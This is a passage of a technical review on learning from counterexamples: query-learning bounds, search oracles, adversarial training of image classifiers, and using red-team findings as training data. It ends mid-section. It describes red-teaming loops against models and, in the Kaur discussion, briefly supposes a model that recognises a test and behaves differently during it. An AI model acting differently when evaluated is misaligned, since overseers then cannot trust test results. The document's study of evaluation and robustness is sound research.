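When the learner must propose a member of the class, a small Littlestone dimension no longer guarantees a small number of rounds. *Bounds in Query Learning* (2019) characterises the worst case using the Littlestone dimension and the strong consistency dimension. The strong consistency dimension is roughly the number of labels it can take to show that no candidate fits a given labelling.

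For singletons, the second quantity is large. The learner can't propose "no" for every input, because that labelling isn't in the class, and it would have to see all 1,000 labels to confirm that no candidate fits. When the learner proposes the singleton at input 17, a hostile searcher returns input 17 with the label "no", which rules out only that candidate. With n singletons, the searcher can force n − 1 rounds, or 999 in this example.

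Braverman and colleagues show that the number of counterexamples a learner needs can depend heavily on how adversarially the searcher chooses them. A wrong singleton differs from the correct one on only two inputs, its own "yes" input and the correct model's. If the searcher picks between them at random, each counterexample has a 50% chance of revealing the answer, so the learner needs about two on average, however many singletons there are.

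They extend this result to all symmetric searchers. A searcher is symmetric if its choice depends on the two models it is comparing but not on which is the proposal. A searcher that picks a mistake at random is symmetric, and so is one that runs a fixed list of tests in order and returns the first failure. The hostile searcher in the singleton example is not symmetric, because it always returns the proposal's "yes" input rather than the correct model's.

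Braverman and colleagues prove that, for every finite class of Littlestone dimension d, a learner restricted to the class needs at most on the order of d rounds on average against any symmetric searcher. Some symmetric searchers force the learner to use at least on the order of d rounds.

The proof relies on the fact that when candidates disagree on an input, the two groups can't both keep dimension d. Suppose the searcher returns input x when comparing models A and B. If the dimension stays at d when A is the proposal and B is correct, it must fall when the roles are reversed. A symmetric searcher returns x equally often in both cases. The learner can therefore choose its proposals partly at random so that every counterexample has at least a 50% chance of lowering the dimension, whichever candidate is correct.

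This gives an average of at most 2d counterexamples. Runs that need many more are rare. *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression* (2023) shows that, with random counterexamples, the chance of needing more than n rounds is at most the chance of getting fewer than d heads in n coin tosses, which is about 2% for d = 10 and n = 30.

The result requires a finite class. Suppose the class has a singleton for every positive whole number and the searcher draws counterexamples from a distribution that gives n probability 2⁻ⁿ. If the correct "yes" input is 50 and the learner proposes 1, the searcher almost certainly returns 1. The correct input can be arbitrarily large, so no single limit on the average number of rounds holds for every target, even though the Littlestone dimension is 1. *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression* restores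 a limit by assuming that the correct model is also drawn at random from a known distribution.

Braverman and colleagues also assume that the learner knows how the searcher selects its examples. Failures that users find by chance are fairly close to random counterexamples. A red team that studies the latest model and looks for gaps near its most recent fix is less likely to be symmetric, so the favourable bound may not apply.

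### Being told only that an answer is wrong

People who flag a chatbot's reply often don't supply a better one. Braverman and colleagues model this by having the searcher return a misclassified input without its correct label. With two possible labels, this loses no information, because the learner can infer the correct one. With k labels, the learner can rule out only the label it predicted, which leaves k − 1 possibilities.

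On the order of d·k·log k rounds are then provably enough on average against a symmetric searcher. With d = 5 and k = 10 possible labels, the number rises from 5 to about 115, ignoring constants and using natural logarithms.

For some classes, no learner can do better. One such class has about kᵈ candidates, and a random counterexample given without its label rules out only about one in k of those remaining. The logarithm of the number of candidates starts at d·log k and falls by about 1/k per round, so reaching a single candidate takes about d·k·log k rounds.

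They leave open how large the penalty is for other classes. A chatbot has an enormous number of possible replies, but many are equally acceptable, so the formula doesn't apply directly. The formula still suggests that a written correction can replace many bare reports of failure.

### Searching for a mistake that all candidates share

A counterexample to one model may give little information about the others. If the learner proposes the interval from 0.2 to 0.4 and the correct one ends at 0.39, a searcher could return 0.395. This corrects the upper end point slightly but does not show whether the model is wrong elsewhere.

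*Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) avoids such uninformative examples by giving the searcher the whole version space, the set of candidates that still fit the labels. Its Search oracle returns an input that every one of these candidates gets wrong, along with the correct label, or reports that none exists. In the paper's example of building a hate speech filter, a random batch of text may contain no hate speech, but an editor can find examples with a simple web search.

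Their algorithm, LARCH, combines these searches with ordinary label requests. It uses a series of model classes, each of which contains the one before. For intervals, the first class contains only the model that answers "no" everywhere, the second adds every single interval, the third adds every union of two intervals, and so on. With no wrong labels, LARCH works as follows:

1. Start with the simplest class, no labels and a loose error target.
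2. Ask the searcher for an input that every remaining candidate in the current class gets wrong.
3. If the searcher returns one, add it to the labelled examples. No candidate in the current class fits it, so move to the smallest class that contains a model consistent with all the labels.
4. If the searcher reports that there is none, stop if the current error target is already at or below ε. Otherwise, halve the target.
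5. Run CAL on the remaining candidates until it reaches the current target, then return to step 2.

CAL requests labels only where the remaining candidates disagree, so it can't detect a mistake that they all share. Search finds these shared mistakes, each of which proves that the current class is too simple. LARCH moves to a larger class only when Search finds one.

The saving is easiest to see when learning a single interval. Without counterexamples, an active learner spends most of its labels looking for the first "yes". The first search starts from a model that answers "no" everywhere, so the counterexample it returns must be a "yes" input. Every interval still consistent with the labels must contain this input, which lowers the disagreement coefficient θ from about 1/ε to at most 4.

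In the earlier example with 1,000 inputs in a row, the learner needed 949 labels to find a one-point interval in 95% of runs. If the searcher gives it one "yes" input, it can find the interval with at most 19 labels, even without knowing the interval's length, by running one binary search to the left and another to the right. With 10,000 inputs, it needs about 9,500 labels without the searcher's example and at most 26 with it. The example reduces the growth in the number of labels from 1/ε to log(1/ε).

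The same approach works for a union of k intervals. Each counterexample is either a "yes" in an interval the learner had missed or a "no" that splits one of the learner's intervals in two. LARCH needs about k + log₂(1/ε) searches, which is about 15 for five intervals and ε = 0.1%. The number of labels grows only as a power of log(1/ε). Beygelzimer and colleagues give a variant, SEABEL, that uses slightly more searches but reduces the label bound by roughly a factor of k.

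Noisy labels reduce the saving. Another variant keeps the reduced disagreement coefficient, but its label bound contains the factor 1 + ν²/ε², where ν is the error of the best model. With ν = 5% and ε = 1%, this factor is 26. Search helps find the right region, but the learner still has to request enough labels there to average out the noise.

A search usually takes more effort than a label. If one search takes as much effort as 500 labels, another version of the algorithm searches only after 500 label requests. If it finds before then that its candidates make too many errors, it moves to a larger class without searching. Its total effort is at most about twice the effort of the labels it needs plus one search for each step up to a larger class.

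### How much the searcher has to know

The theorem requires that whenever all the remaining candidates share a mistake, the searcher finds such a mistake and labels it correctly.

Shared mistakes are well defined for intervals but not for flexible neural networks. If a class can fit any labels, then for every unlabelled input some remaining candidate gives the right answer. The Search oracle therefore always reports no shared mistakes, even if the trained network makes many mistakes. A developer could train several networks and look for inputs that they all get wrong, but the theorem doesn't cover this substitute.

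The assumption that labels are correct is more reasonable. An annotator has to label a random input even if it is ambiguous, whereas a searcher can choose to return only clear cases. Beygelzimer and colleagues give the example of an editor who reports unquestionable hate speech that the filter let through. The assumption becomes doubtful if the searcher gets paid for each failure and starts to submit borderline examples.

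The third demand is the hardest to meet. LARCH treats "none found" as proof that no counterexample exists. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this answer can even replace a label. To learn the label of 0.5 in a threshold problem, the learner asks for an input that every threshold labelling 0.5 "yes" gets wrong. If the searcher finds none, the learner records "yes" as the label of 0.5. That label is false if the searcher overlooked a counterexample.

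An incomplete search can also make LARCH stop too early. Suppose the correct model consists of two intervals, and the searcher never finds the second, which contains 2% of inputs. CAL doesn't request labels there if all its candidates predict "no". LARCH then outputs a model with an error of about 2%, although its target may have been 0.1%. A random sample of about 150 labeled inputs would have had a 95% chance of including one from the missing interval.

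Angluin recognised that even an expert can't be expected to confirm that a model is completely correct, and suggested checking each proposed model on random labelled examples instead. An example that contradicts the model serves as the counterexample, and if there is none, the learner accepts the model. This guarantees only that the accepted model's error is probably small. To keep the total chance of accepting a model that is wrong on more than 0.1% of examples under 5%, the learner can allow a 2.5% chance for the first check, 1.25% for the second, and so on, halving each time. The first model must then match about 3,700 random labels, and the tenth about 9,900.

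Most checks on a poor model end early, at the first mistake, but the final check uses all its labels because it finds no mistakes. A searcher can therefore reduce the labels needed to improve a model, but confirming the result by random testing still takes a number of labels proportional to 1/ε.

### What an unsuccessful search proves

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a developer should learn from a test that finds no failures. Suppose the developer thinks a model is equally likely to fail on 0.1% or 0.05% of prompts. After 520 prompts without a failure, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to about 44%. Halving the odds of the higher rate would take about 1,400 prompts without a failure. If the two rates were 1% and 0.5%, the same 520 prompts would lower the probability of the higher rate to about 7%.

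A skilled search can provide stronger evidence with far fewer attempts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of models with a serious fault and 10% of models that are acceptably safe. One unsuccessful campaign then reduces the probability of a serious fault from 50% to 10%, which is as informative as about 4,400 prompts in the first test. If the campaign would succeed against 90% of both kinds of model, its failure would leave the probability at 50%.

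When a red team finds no failures, a high success rate is therefore not enough to reassure the developer, who also needs to know how often the team succeeds against acceptable models. Kaur's percentages are illustrative, and the calculation assumes independent attempts. If a model recognises a test and behaves differently during it, the results no longer indicate how it behaves in ordinary use.

Some tasks do allow a complete search. A regular expression is a pattern that describes a set of strings, and a program can check whether two patterns describe the same set. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) used this check to test whether language models learn from counterexamples. A model received labelled strings and proposed a pattern. If the pattern was wrong, the program returned strings that the pattern misclassified.

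On the hardest group of simple patterns, which had loops nested four deep, the model found the correct pattern in 3.2% of 63 runs when it received randomly sampled strings. With counterexamples, it succeeded in 23.8%. When it also reviewed its earlier reasoning and repaired proposals that didn't fit the known examples, it succeeded in 38.1%. A stronger model, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, reached 85.7% with the full method.

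Part of the gain came from the format of the counterexamples. Many of them described several strings at once, such as all strings with any digit in a certain position. In a smaller comparison on patterns with loops nested three deep, the full method succeeded in 76.2% of runs with these grouped counterexamples and 52.4% with individual strings. With random strings and no review or repair steps, the success rate was 19.0%. The experiment supports using counterexamples when a program can find them exactly, but nobody has a comparable check for whether a chatbot's replies are safe.

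### Knowing where feedback is unreliable

A searcher who doesn't know the correct answers may still be able to identify inputs on which people's labels are misleading. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) claims that knowing which inputs are affected is enough to overcome the problem of misleading labels. It compares a lower bound for learners in general with an upper bound for a learner that has a "calibration oracle", which flags those inputs.

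A fraction α of inputs are hard. On these, people choose one of two actions with probability 1/2 + ε, where ε is small and is not the target error. On all other inputs, they choose each action with equal probability. The best action on hard inputs differs between two possible worlds, and the learner must determine which world it is in. A wrong conclusion results in a loss of γ, and the expected loss must be at most η.

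After n inputs, the lower bound on the expected loss is about (γ/4)·exp(−8nαε²) for small ε. With the oracle, ln(γ/η)/(2αε²) inputs are enough on average. Both results give a number of inputs proportional to 1/(αε²), so the oracle doesn't improve how the number grows as α or ε shrinks. For α = 1%, ε = 0.1 and a loss of one tenth of γ, the lower bound is about 1,100 inputs and the upper bound about 11,500.

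Both numbers, which Gaikwad calls queries, count every input drawn, including those for which the learner requests no label. The factor 1/α is the average number of draws needed to reach a hard input. If the learner requests labels only for flagged inputs, it needs ln(γ/η)/(2ε²) labels, or about 115 in this example. Requesting a label for every input would take a hundred times as many, so the oracle reduces the number of labels needed but not the number of draws.

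The two bounds also don't measure the value of the oracle. The hard inputs are the same in both worlds, so the lower bound applies equally to a learner that knows from the start which inputs are hard, and it doesn't account for the difficulty of finding them.

An imprecise flag can lose most of the saving in labels. If it catches 90% of hard inputs but also marks 5% of the others, only about 15% of flagged inputs are hard. The labels on the rest are random, which narrows the overall majority. A majority vote over all the flagged inputs then needs about 4,900 labels instead of 115.

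The claim has a more basic problem. Suppose people choose action A over action B 60% of the time on hard inputs. This could happen because A is better and people lean towards the right answer, or because B is better and they lean towards the wrong one. The labels look the same either way, so no number of them is enough to determine which action is better, even with an exact list of the hard inputs.

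Gaikwad's definition of the two worlds produces this situation when there are only two actions. The proofs avoid it by treating each label as if it showed whether the person chose the truly better action, which the learner can't observe. The majority vote works if people lean towards the better action in both worlds, but then the labels are noisy rather than misleading.

To correct misleading labels, the learner must know where they occur and in which direction they are biased. A searcher who returns a hard input with its correct answer, as the Search oracle does, supplies the missing information. When there are only two possible worlds, one such example is enough.

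## Adversarial training against small input changes

A change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence. Adversarial training uses inputs changed in this way as counterexamples. An attack algorithm starts from a labelled example and searches for a nearby input that the current model gets wrong.

The training objective contains one optimisation inside another:

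minimise over θ: Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of L(f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ)

Here θ is the parameters of the network f, (xᵢ, yᵢ) is a labelled example, δ is the change to the input, r is the largest change allowed, and L is the loss, which is higher for worse answers. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst allowed version of each xᵢ, whereas ordinary training uses xᵢ itself. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, r is usually 8/255, so the attack can raise or lower each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

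### One round of training

Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a large network. The usual approximation is an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). One round of training works like this:

1. Take a labelled image, such as a cat, and shift its colour values at random within the limit.
2. Work out for each value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and move it a small step in that direction.
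3. Pull back any value that has gone past the limit. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
4. Update the network so that it is more likely to answer "cat" on the altered image.

The next attack on the same image runs against the updated network, which may fail on a different change. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) used ten steps per attack on CIFAR-10. Each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training update, so ten-step attacks multiply the computation needed for training by roughly eleven.

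Adversarial training doesn't require any new labels, because each altered image keeps the label of the original. If the attack alters each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 once per pass, 100 passes produce 5 million altered images using only the original 50,000 labels.

The inherited label is wrong if an allowed change alters the correct answer. For the threshold at 0.5, an attack with r = 0.01 can move an input from 0.495 to 0.503. The correct label is now "yes", but the training example is still labelled "no". Even the correct threshold then counts as failing on the 2% of inputs within 0.01 of 0.5. In text, a single added character can turn a dose of 5 mg into 50 mg, so the changed text can't automatically keep the label "safe".

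Developers who allow larger changes may need people to check them. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) covered photographs with geometric patterns and asked six people to classify 25 of them at each of four levels of opacity, which took 600 judgements for one type of change. The participants' average accuracy was above 93% at every level, which confirmed that the original labels still applied.

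### Feeding mistakes to an online learner

PGD can miss a change that would make the model answer wrongly, but the theory starts with an idealised attack that never does. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2020), in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, define an oracle that receives a model and a labelled example. The oracle either returns an allowed change that causes a wrong answer or confirms that none exists. In later work, the authors call this a perfect attack oracle. The learner doesn't have to know which changes are allowed.

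A model's robust error is the probability that a random example has at least one allowed change on which the model is wrong. The 2020 algorithm assumes that some model in the class has a robust error of zero. It also uses an online learner that makes at most M mistakes on any sequence of examples that fits the class. The loop is short:

1. Draw a random labelled example and ask the oracle to attack the current model on it.
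2. If the oracle returns a changed input, give that input and the original label to the online learner, which revises the model.
3. If the oracle confirms that no change works, keep the model.
4. Stop when the same model has survived (1/ε)·ln(M/δ) examples in a row.

Montasser and colleagues prove that this takes at most 2(M/ε)·ln(M/δ) labelled examples and the same number of oracle calls. With M = 20, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 24,000. At most 20 of the oracle calls lead to an update, and each of the others only confirms that the current model is robust on one example.

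The required streak in this case is about 600 examples. A model with a robust error above 1% has at most about a 0.24% chance of getting through that many without a mistake. The run produces at most 21 models, so the chance of accepting a bad one is at most about 5%. The loop would stop within 12,600 examples even if each of the 20 mistakes came just before the end of a streak.

Each of these examples needs a label, because the oracle can't detect a mistake without the correct answer. As with Angluin's random checks, most labels go towards testing a model that is already good.

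The guarantee depends on the online learner. If the learner works only on random examples, the number of oracle calls can be as large as the number of allowed changes to one input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and with r = 8/255 each can take up to 17 settings, so there can be up to 17^3072 allowed changes, a number with 3,780 digits.

### Trading labels for attacks

The smallest possible mistake bound M is the Littlestone dimension of the class. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, prove that a class is robustly learnable with a perfect attack oracle exactly when this dimension is finite. Ordinary passive learning requires only a finite VC dimension.

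A simplified threshold problem shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the data contain two equally common inputs, 0 with the label "no" and 1 with the label "yes". The attack can move 0 anywhere up to a secret point t, and 1 anywhere down to just above t. Only a model with its cut-off exactly at t is robust. If t has a million possible positions and the oracle always returns the changed input closest to the proposed cut-off, the learner finds out from each attack only which side of that cut-off t is on. It then needs about 20 attacks. If t can be anywhere on a continuous line, no fixed number of attacks is enough.

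More labels wouldn't help, since the learner already has the label of every original input. In ordinary learning, an endless series of counterexamples on a line did little harm because they affected an ever smaller share of inputs. Here the attacker can move half of all inputs into any remaining gap, however small.

When the Littlestone dimension is finite, the learner can reduce the number of labels by using more attacks. In the table, L is the Littlestone dimension, d is the VC dimension, and d* is the VC dimension with the roles of models and inputs exchanged. It leaves out constants and some logarithmic factors:

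| Method | Labelled examples | Oracle calls |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after a long enough streak | L·ln(L/δ)/ε | L·ln(L/δ)/ε |
| Attack the same examples repeatedly | (L + ln(1/δ))/ε | L·(L + ln(1/δ))/ε |
| Combine many robust models by vote | d·d*²/ε | L·2^(d²·d*²) |

For L = 20, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the second method needs about 2,300 labels and 46,000 oracle calls. It repeatedly goes through a fixed set of examples until one model withstands attacks on all of them, much as practical adversarial training makes many passes over its data.

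The third method's label count doesn't depend on L, which helps when L is far larger than d, but the method can need an enormous number of attacks. Even if d and d* are both only 3, the exponential factor is 2⁸¹, or about 2 × 10²⁴. Montasser and colleagues leave open how far the number of attacks can be reduced. They show that some classes with a small VC dimension need on the order of L oracle calls, even if the learner knows the distribution of the original examples perfectly.

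The results are weaker when no model in the class is fully robust. A fairly simple algorithm guarantees a robust error of at most twice the best possible, plus ε. If the best model fails on 10% of examples, that allows a little over 20%. Another version removes the factor of two, but it needs a number of oracle calls exponential in the number of labelled examples.

Real attacks also miss some failures. For an imperfect attack that doesn't change over time, a version of the streak method produces a model that rarely fails against that attack, though it may still fail often against a stronger one. If the developer can keep updating the deployed model and the class contains a fully robust model, the best online learner allows at most L successful attacks in total, however the attacker adapts.

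None of this proves that ordinary adversarial training works for neural networks. Montasser and colleagues note that no formal guarantee was known even against new attacks by the algorithm used in training.

### Worst-case examples and ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training could affect how many labels a model needs in two ways, which are easy to confuse. Training on worst-case examples might reduce the number needed for good accuracy on unaltered inputs. But a model that must also withstand attacks might need more labels than one that doesn't.

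In image experiments, adversarial training has made the same labels less useful for ordinary accuracy. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, trained two networks on the same 10,000 easy CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy on unaltered test images was 78.5% with standard training and 61.6% with adversarial training. It was plausible that adversarial training would instead reduce the number of labels needed for ordinary accuracy, because it applies each label to many nearby inputs, including some that the model would have got wrong.

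Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved for two simple data distributions that extra training data can make a robust model fall further behind a standard one on unaltered inputs. They also worked out when more data starts to narrow the gap.

Small worst-case changes to inputs can still be useful when labels are scarce. Virtual adversarial training, a method designed to improve accuracy on ordinary inputs, applies these changes to unlabelled inputs and penalises the model when its answer changes. Any saving in labels comes from the unlabelled data and the assumption that nearby inputs share an answer. The worst-case changes only show where the model violates that assumption.

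### How much more data robustness needs

Schmidt and colleagues gave the classic analysis of the second effect in 2018. They studied two classes of inputs with d features each. In this example, d is also the VC dimension of the linear classifiers that separate the classes. Each feature averages about +1 in one class and about −1 in the other, with added random noise whose size is proportional to d^(1/4).

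The noise hides most of the signal in any one feature, but the signal adds up over thousands of features, so one labelled example is enough for an ordinary error of at most 1%. One example is no longer enough if an attacker can shift every feature by r, because the learner's weight for each feature is still mostly noise and the attacker can exploit all the wrong weights at once. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in each weight to about d^(1/4)/√n. The attack becomes harmless once r times that amount falls below a constant, so n must be on the order of r²√d.

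They proved that no learning algorithm can improve on this by more than a factor of about log d, where d is the number of features. When d grows from 10,000 to a million, ordinary learning still needs only one example, but robust learning needs ten times as many as before.

The number of extra examples needed depends on the data. If every feature is exactly +1 or −1, the learner can round each input before classifying it, which undoes any change smaller than 1. One example is then enough for robustness too. Experiments on MNIST, a set of nearly black-and-white handwritten digits, were consistent with this, as adding a rounding step to the network greatly reduced the number of images needed. Rounding made no significant difference on colour photographs. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified 87% of unaltered test images correctly but only 47% of attacked ones, although it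 had learned to resist almost every attack on its training images.

### Replacing labels with unlabelled data

Much of the extra data that adversarial training needs doesn't have to be labeled. A model fails under attack either because it was wrong about the original input or because its answer changes when the input does. Testing for the second kind of failure doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Several groups used this idea independently in 2019, including Zhai, Cai and colleagues in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*.

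Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, combined two ways of using unlabelled images. They penalised the network when an attack changed its prediction. They also trained an ordinary classifier on the few labelled images, used it to label the rest, and treated those labels as correct during adversarial training. For the two-class problem from 2018, they proved that one labelled example and on the order of r²√d unlabelled ones are enough.

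Their experiments gave these accuracies under attack. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers:

| Data | Labelled images only | With extra unlabelled images | With labels for the extra images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: 4,000 labelled, 32,000 extra | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| SVHN: 1,000 labelled, 60,000 extra | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% |

By these figures, adding unlabelled images gave 94% of the gain from adding labelled ones on CIFAR-10 and 91% on SVHN, slightly less than the "over 95%" in the paper's abstract. On CIFAR-10, training with 4,000 labels worked almost as well as training with 36,000.

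The guessed labels didn't have to be very accurate. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, robust accuracy barely changed as the share of wrong guesses rose from 7% to 23%. Even with 48% wrong, it was 6.3 percentage points higher than with the best method that used no unlabelled data. A wrongly labelled image can still train the network to give the same answer before and after an attack.

The images have to be relevant. Uesato and colleagues also added images from web searches to the full CIFAR-10 training set. With a network of the same size, adding 200,000 images raised accuracy under their strongest attack from 52.6% to 53.4%. With 500,000, accuracy fell to 49.0%, which they attributed to a larger share of images outside the ten classes. Larger networks made better use of the 200,000 images and reached 56.3%.

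Training on only a selected subset of the unlabelled images can also save computation. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (2025) describes experiments that used only 50,000 of 500,000 available images. When 1% or 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels were available, selecting images with CLIP, a model already trained on images and captions, gave better robust accuracy than selecting them with a model trained for the task. With 20% or more of the labels, the task-specific model did as well or better.

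### Where the label requirement stands in 2026

Hanneke and Shaeiri changed the theoretical answer in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026). They proved that robust learning needs at most on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε labelled examples in the realizable setting, where some model in the class has no robust error. In the agnostic setting, ε² replaces ε. Both rates match the worst-case rates for ordinary passive learning, and they hold whatever changes the attacker can make.

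A month earlier, *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) had also reached d/ε, by training models on random subsets of the data and combining their predictions by vote. The d/ε bound removes a factor of log k found in one earlier bound, where k is the number of allowed changes to each input. For the CIFAR-10 changes described above, ln k is about 8,700.

This is consistent with the 2018 result, because robustness can make an easy problem need more examples without raising the worst-case limit. With 10,000 features and ε = 1%, the general formula gives a million labels for both ordinary and robust learning, ignoring constants. The two-class problem needs far fewer, with one example enough for ordinary accuracy and on the order of 100·r² for robustness.

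The new bounds also do not solve the computational problem. The voting method repeatedly calls a procedure that finds the model with the fewest worst-case mistakes on its training data. For large neural networks, adversarial training only approximates such a procedure. And the agnostic guarantee compares the learner with the most robust model in the class, which may fail often.

Letting a model fail on a small share of the allowed input changes can sometimes reduce the amount of data it needs. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves that, for one specially constructed class, this removes a factor of log(1/ρ) from the amount of data, where ρ is the share of changes on which the model may fail. With ρ = 1%, the factor is about 4.6. The proof doesn't establish how much less data a typical network would need.

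Some labelled examples make a network less robust. Lee and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often networks misclassified them during training. Removing the 10,000 hardest raised accuracy under attack from 51.8% to 53.4%, while removing the 10,000 easiest lowered it to 49.7%. The network tended to memorise the hard images. It resisted attacks on almost all of the 5,000 hardest when they were in its training data, but on almost none when they were left out.

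Removing hard images lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 87.2% to 84.7%, and the gain in robustness began to shrink once more than about 20% of the training set was gone. The result is still a reason not to spend a labelling budget on whatever the current model finds hardest, because those labels can make the model less robust.

Robustness to broader kinds of change also improves slowly with more data. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 vision models on altered images, including images with masks, corruptions and different artistic styles. The attack success rate was about 3 percentage points lower with ten times as much training data, and about 13 points lower with ten times as many parameters. Most of the models had no adversarial training, and those trained on more data also tended to be larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data. Some models trained on carefully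 selected images did better than others trained on far more images.

Slightly altered CIFAR-10 images keep the labels of the originals, and those labels may now partly limit measured accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports adversarial training on enough synthetic images that the network saw each only once. According to Zimmerli and colleagues, accuracy under attack in that work levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images also fooled people. More training images can't correct a test that counts the model as wrong for giving the same answer as a person. Someone has to review the altered images and relabel or exclude them.

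## Red-team findings as training data

Adversarial training on images reuses the original labels, but a red team that writes new text has none to reuse. People or a trained judge must decide whether each finding is a real failure and what the model should have done instead. Training on such findings works as a loop:

1. People or models search for inputs on which the current model fails.
2. Checkers confirm each failure and supply the correct label or a better response.
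3. The developer adds the corrected examples to the training data and retrains the model.
4. The search starts again against the new model.

The second step can overturn many of the findings. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) ran this loop on a classifier that looks for injuries to characters in short pieces of fiction. Contractors could submit a piece only if the classifier rated it safe and they believed it described an injury. Labellers then judged that only 46% of the 1,492 handwritten pieces in the training set described an injury.

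### What would show a saving

Retraining on red-team findings usually corrects those failures, but that doesn't show that labeling them was more useful than labeling random examples. To find out, the developer needs to train a second model on the same number of labeled examples, drawn at random, and test both models on failures that the red team didn't supply, such as those from ordinary use or a different method of attack.

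They also need a test on harmless requests, because a chatbot that refuses everything never gives an unsafe reply. Finally, the comparison should include search time, because a red-team finding takes longer to produce than a random label. Comparing the two at equal numbers of labels leaves out that extra time.

### Questions written to fool a model

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomised experiment with 741 question writers. One group tried to fool BERT, a language model that answered questions by highlighting words in a Wikipedia passage. A second group tried to fool a similar model, ELECTRA, and a third wrote questions without a model. All writers earned $0.75 for five questions, and those trying to fool a model earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong.

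The researchers then built three training sets of equal size. If three of the five questions on a passage had fooled BERT, the first set included those three, the second included three picked at random from the same five, and the third included three from the group that had no model. Each set had about 11,300 questions. The sets for ELECTRA, built the same way, had about 14,600 each.

Training on adversarial questions improved results on other adversarial tests. One earlier test consisted of questions written to fool RoBERTa, another language model. RoBERTa gave the exact answer to 21.9% of these test questions after training on the questions that had fooled BERT, compared with 12.8% after training on ordinary questions.

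On twelve outside datasets, however, training on ordinary questions usually gave better results. For BERT itself, the advantage was significant on nine of the twelve. On biomedical questions, for example, BERT gave the exact answer 35.1% of the time after training on ordinary questions and 23.5% after training on those that had fooled it. RoBERTa did better with adversarial questions on DROP, which tests numerical reasoning, but DROP was also collected adversarially.

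The bonus changed which questions people asked. BERT was probably good at questions about dates and people, so writers had less reason to ask them. In a validation set of 1,130 ordinary questions, 148 began with "when" and 220 with "who". Among 1,130 questions that fooled BERT, only 50 began with "when" and 159 with "who". A model trained on questions that fooled BERT gets less practice on common questions.

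Keeping only the successful attacks made this worse. Training on a random sample of the questions written to fool BERT, whether or not they succeeded, gave 30.3% accuracy on the biomedical questions, about midway between the other two results. Adding the original training data didn't always solve the problem. BERT trained on 23,100 original questions scored 11.3% on SearchQA, a set of quiz questions. Adding 11,300 questions that had fooled it lowered the score to 8.7%, while adding as many ordinary questions raised it to 13.6%.

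Comparing sets of equal size also leaves out some of the writers' work. They wrote about 50,000 questions to try to fool BERT, but fewer than 14,000 successful ones went into the training, validation and test sets.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

The writers in that experiment faced one fixed model. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, tested whether a longer loop would give better results. The model's task was to decide whether a sentence follows from a passage. In each of twenty rounds, workers wrote 550 sentences about the same ten passages under each of three conditions. One group wrote without a model, one tried to fool a fixed model, and one tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round.

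The main test used 979 sentences that researchers had written without a model. For the first four rounds, training on ordinary examples gave the best accuracy. After twenty rounds, training on examples written against the updated model gave 84.4% accuracy, with 26% fewer errors than training on ordinary examples, which implies about 79% accuracy for the ordinary examples. Examples written against the unchanging model gave a result in between. People scored 93.2%.

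Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. Wallace and colleagues still considered a few adversarial examples better value than many ordinary ones, because more ordinary data had stopped improving accuracy.

Several differences from the question-answering experiment could explain the better result. When the model changes every round, a trick that works early may stop working later, so workers have to find new ones. Each passage also had about 700 training examples, enough to include both common and unusual cases, compared with about three in the question-answering sets for BERT. The researchers kept all examples with confirmed labels, including those that hadn't fooled the model.

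The adversarial examples were also more varied. In sets of equal size, those written against the updated model contained about 25,600 different word pairs, while the ordinary ones contained 23,300. Their labels were also harder to guess from their wording alone. A model that saw the sentence without the passage guessed the right label for 69.7% of them, compared with 75.4% of ordinary examples.

The test used the same ten passages as the training data, which also favoured the adversarial examples. On two outside test sets, all three kinds of data gave about the same accuracy, and none clearly improved on the initial model. The experiment therefore supports using a long loop to cover a narrow task thoroughly, but it doesn't show that the benefit extends to other material.

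### When failures are already rare

The models in both experiments made many mistakes. In the injury experiment, a classifier checked each sentence that a language model proposed to continue a story. It rarely missed an injury, because Ziegler and colleagues had set it to reject anything doubtful, including about a quarter of harmless sentences.

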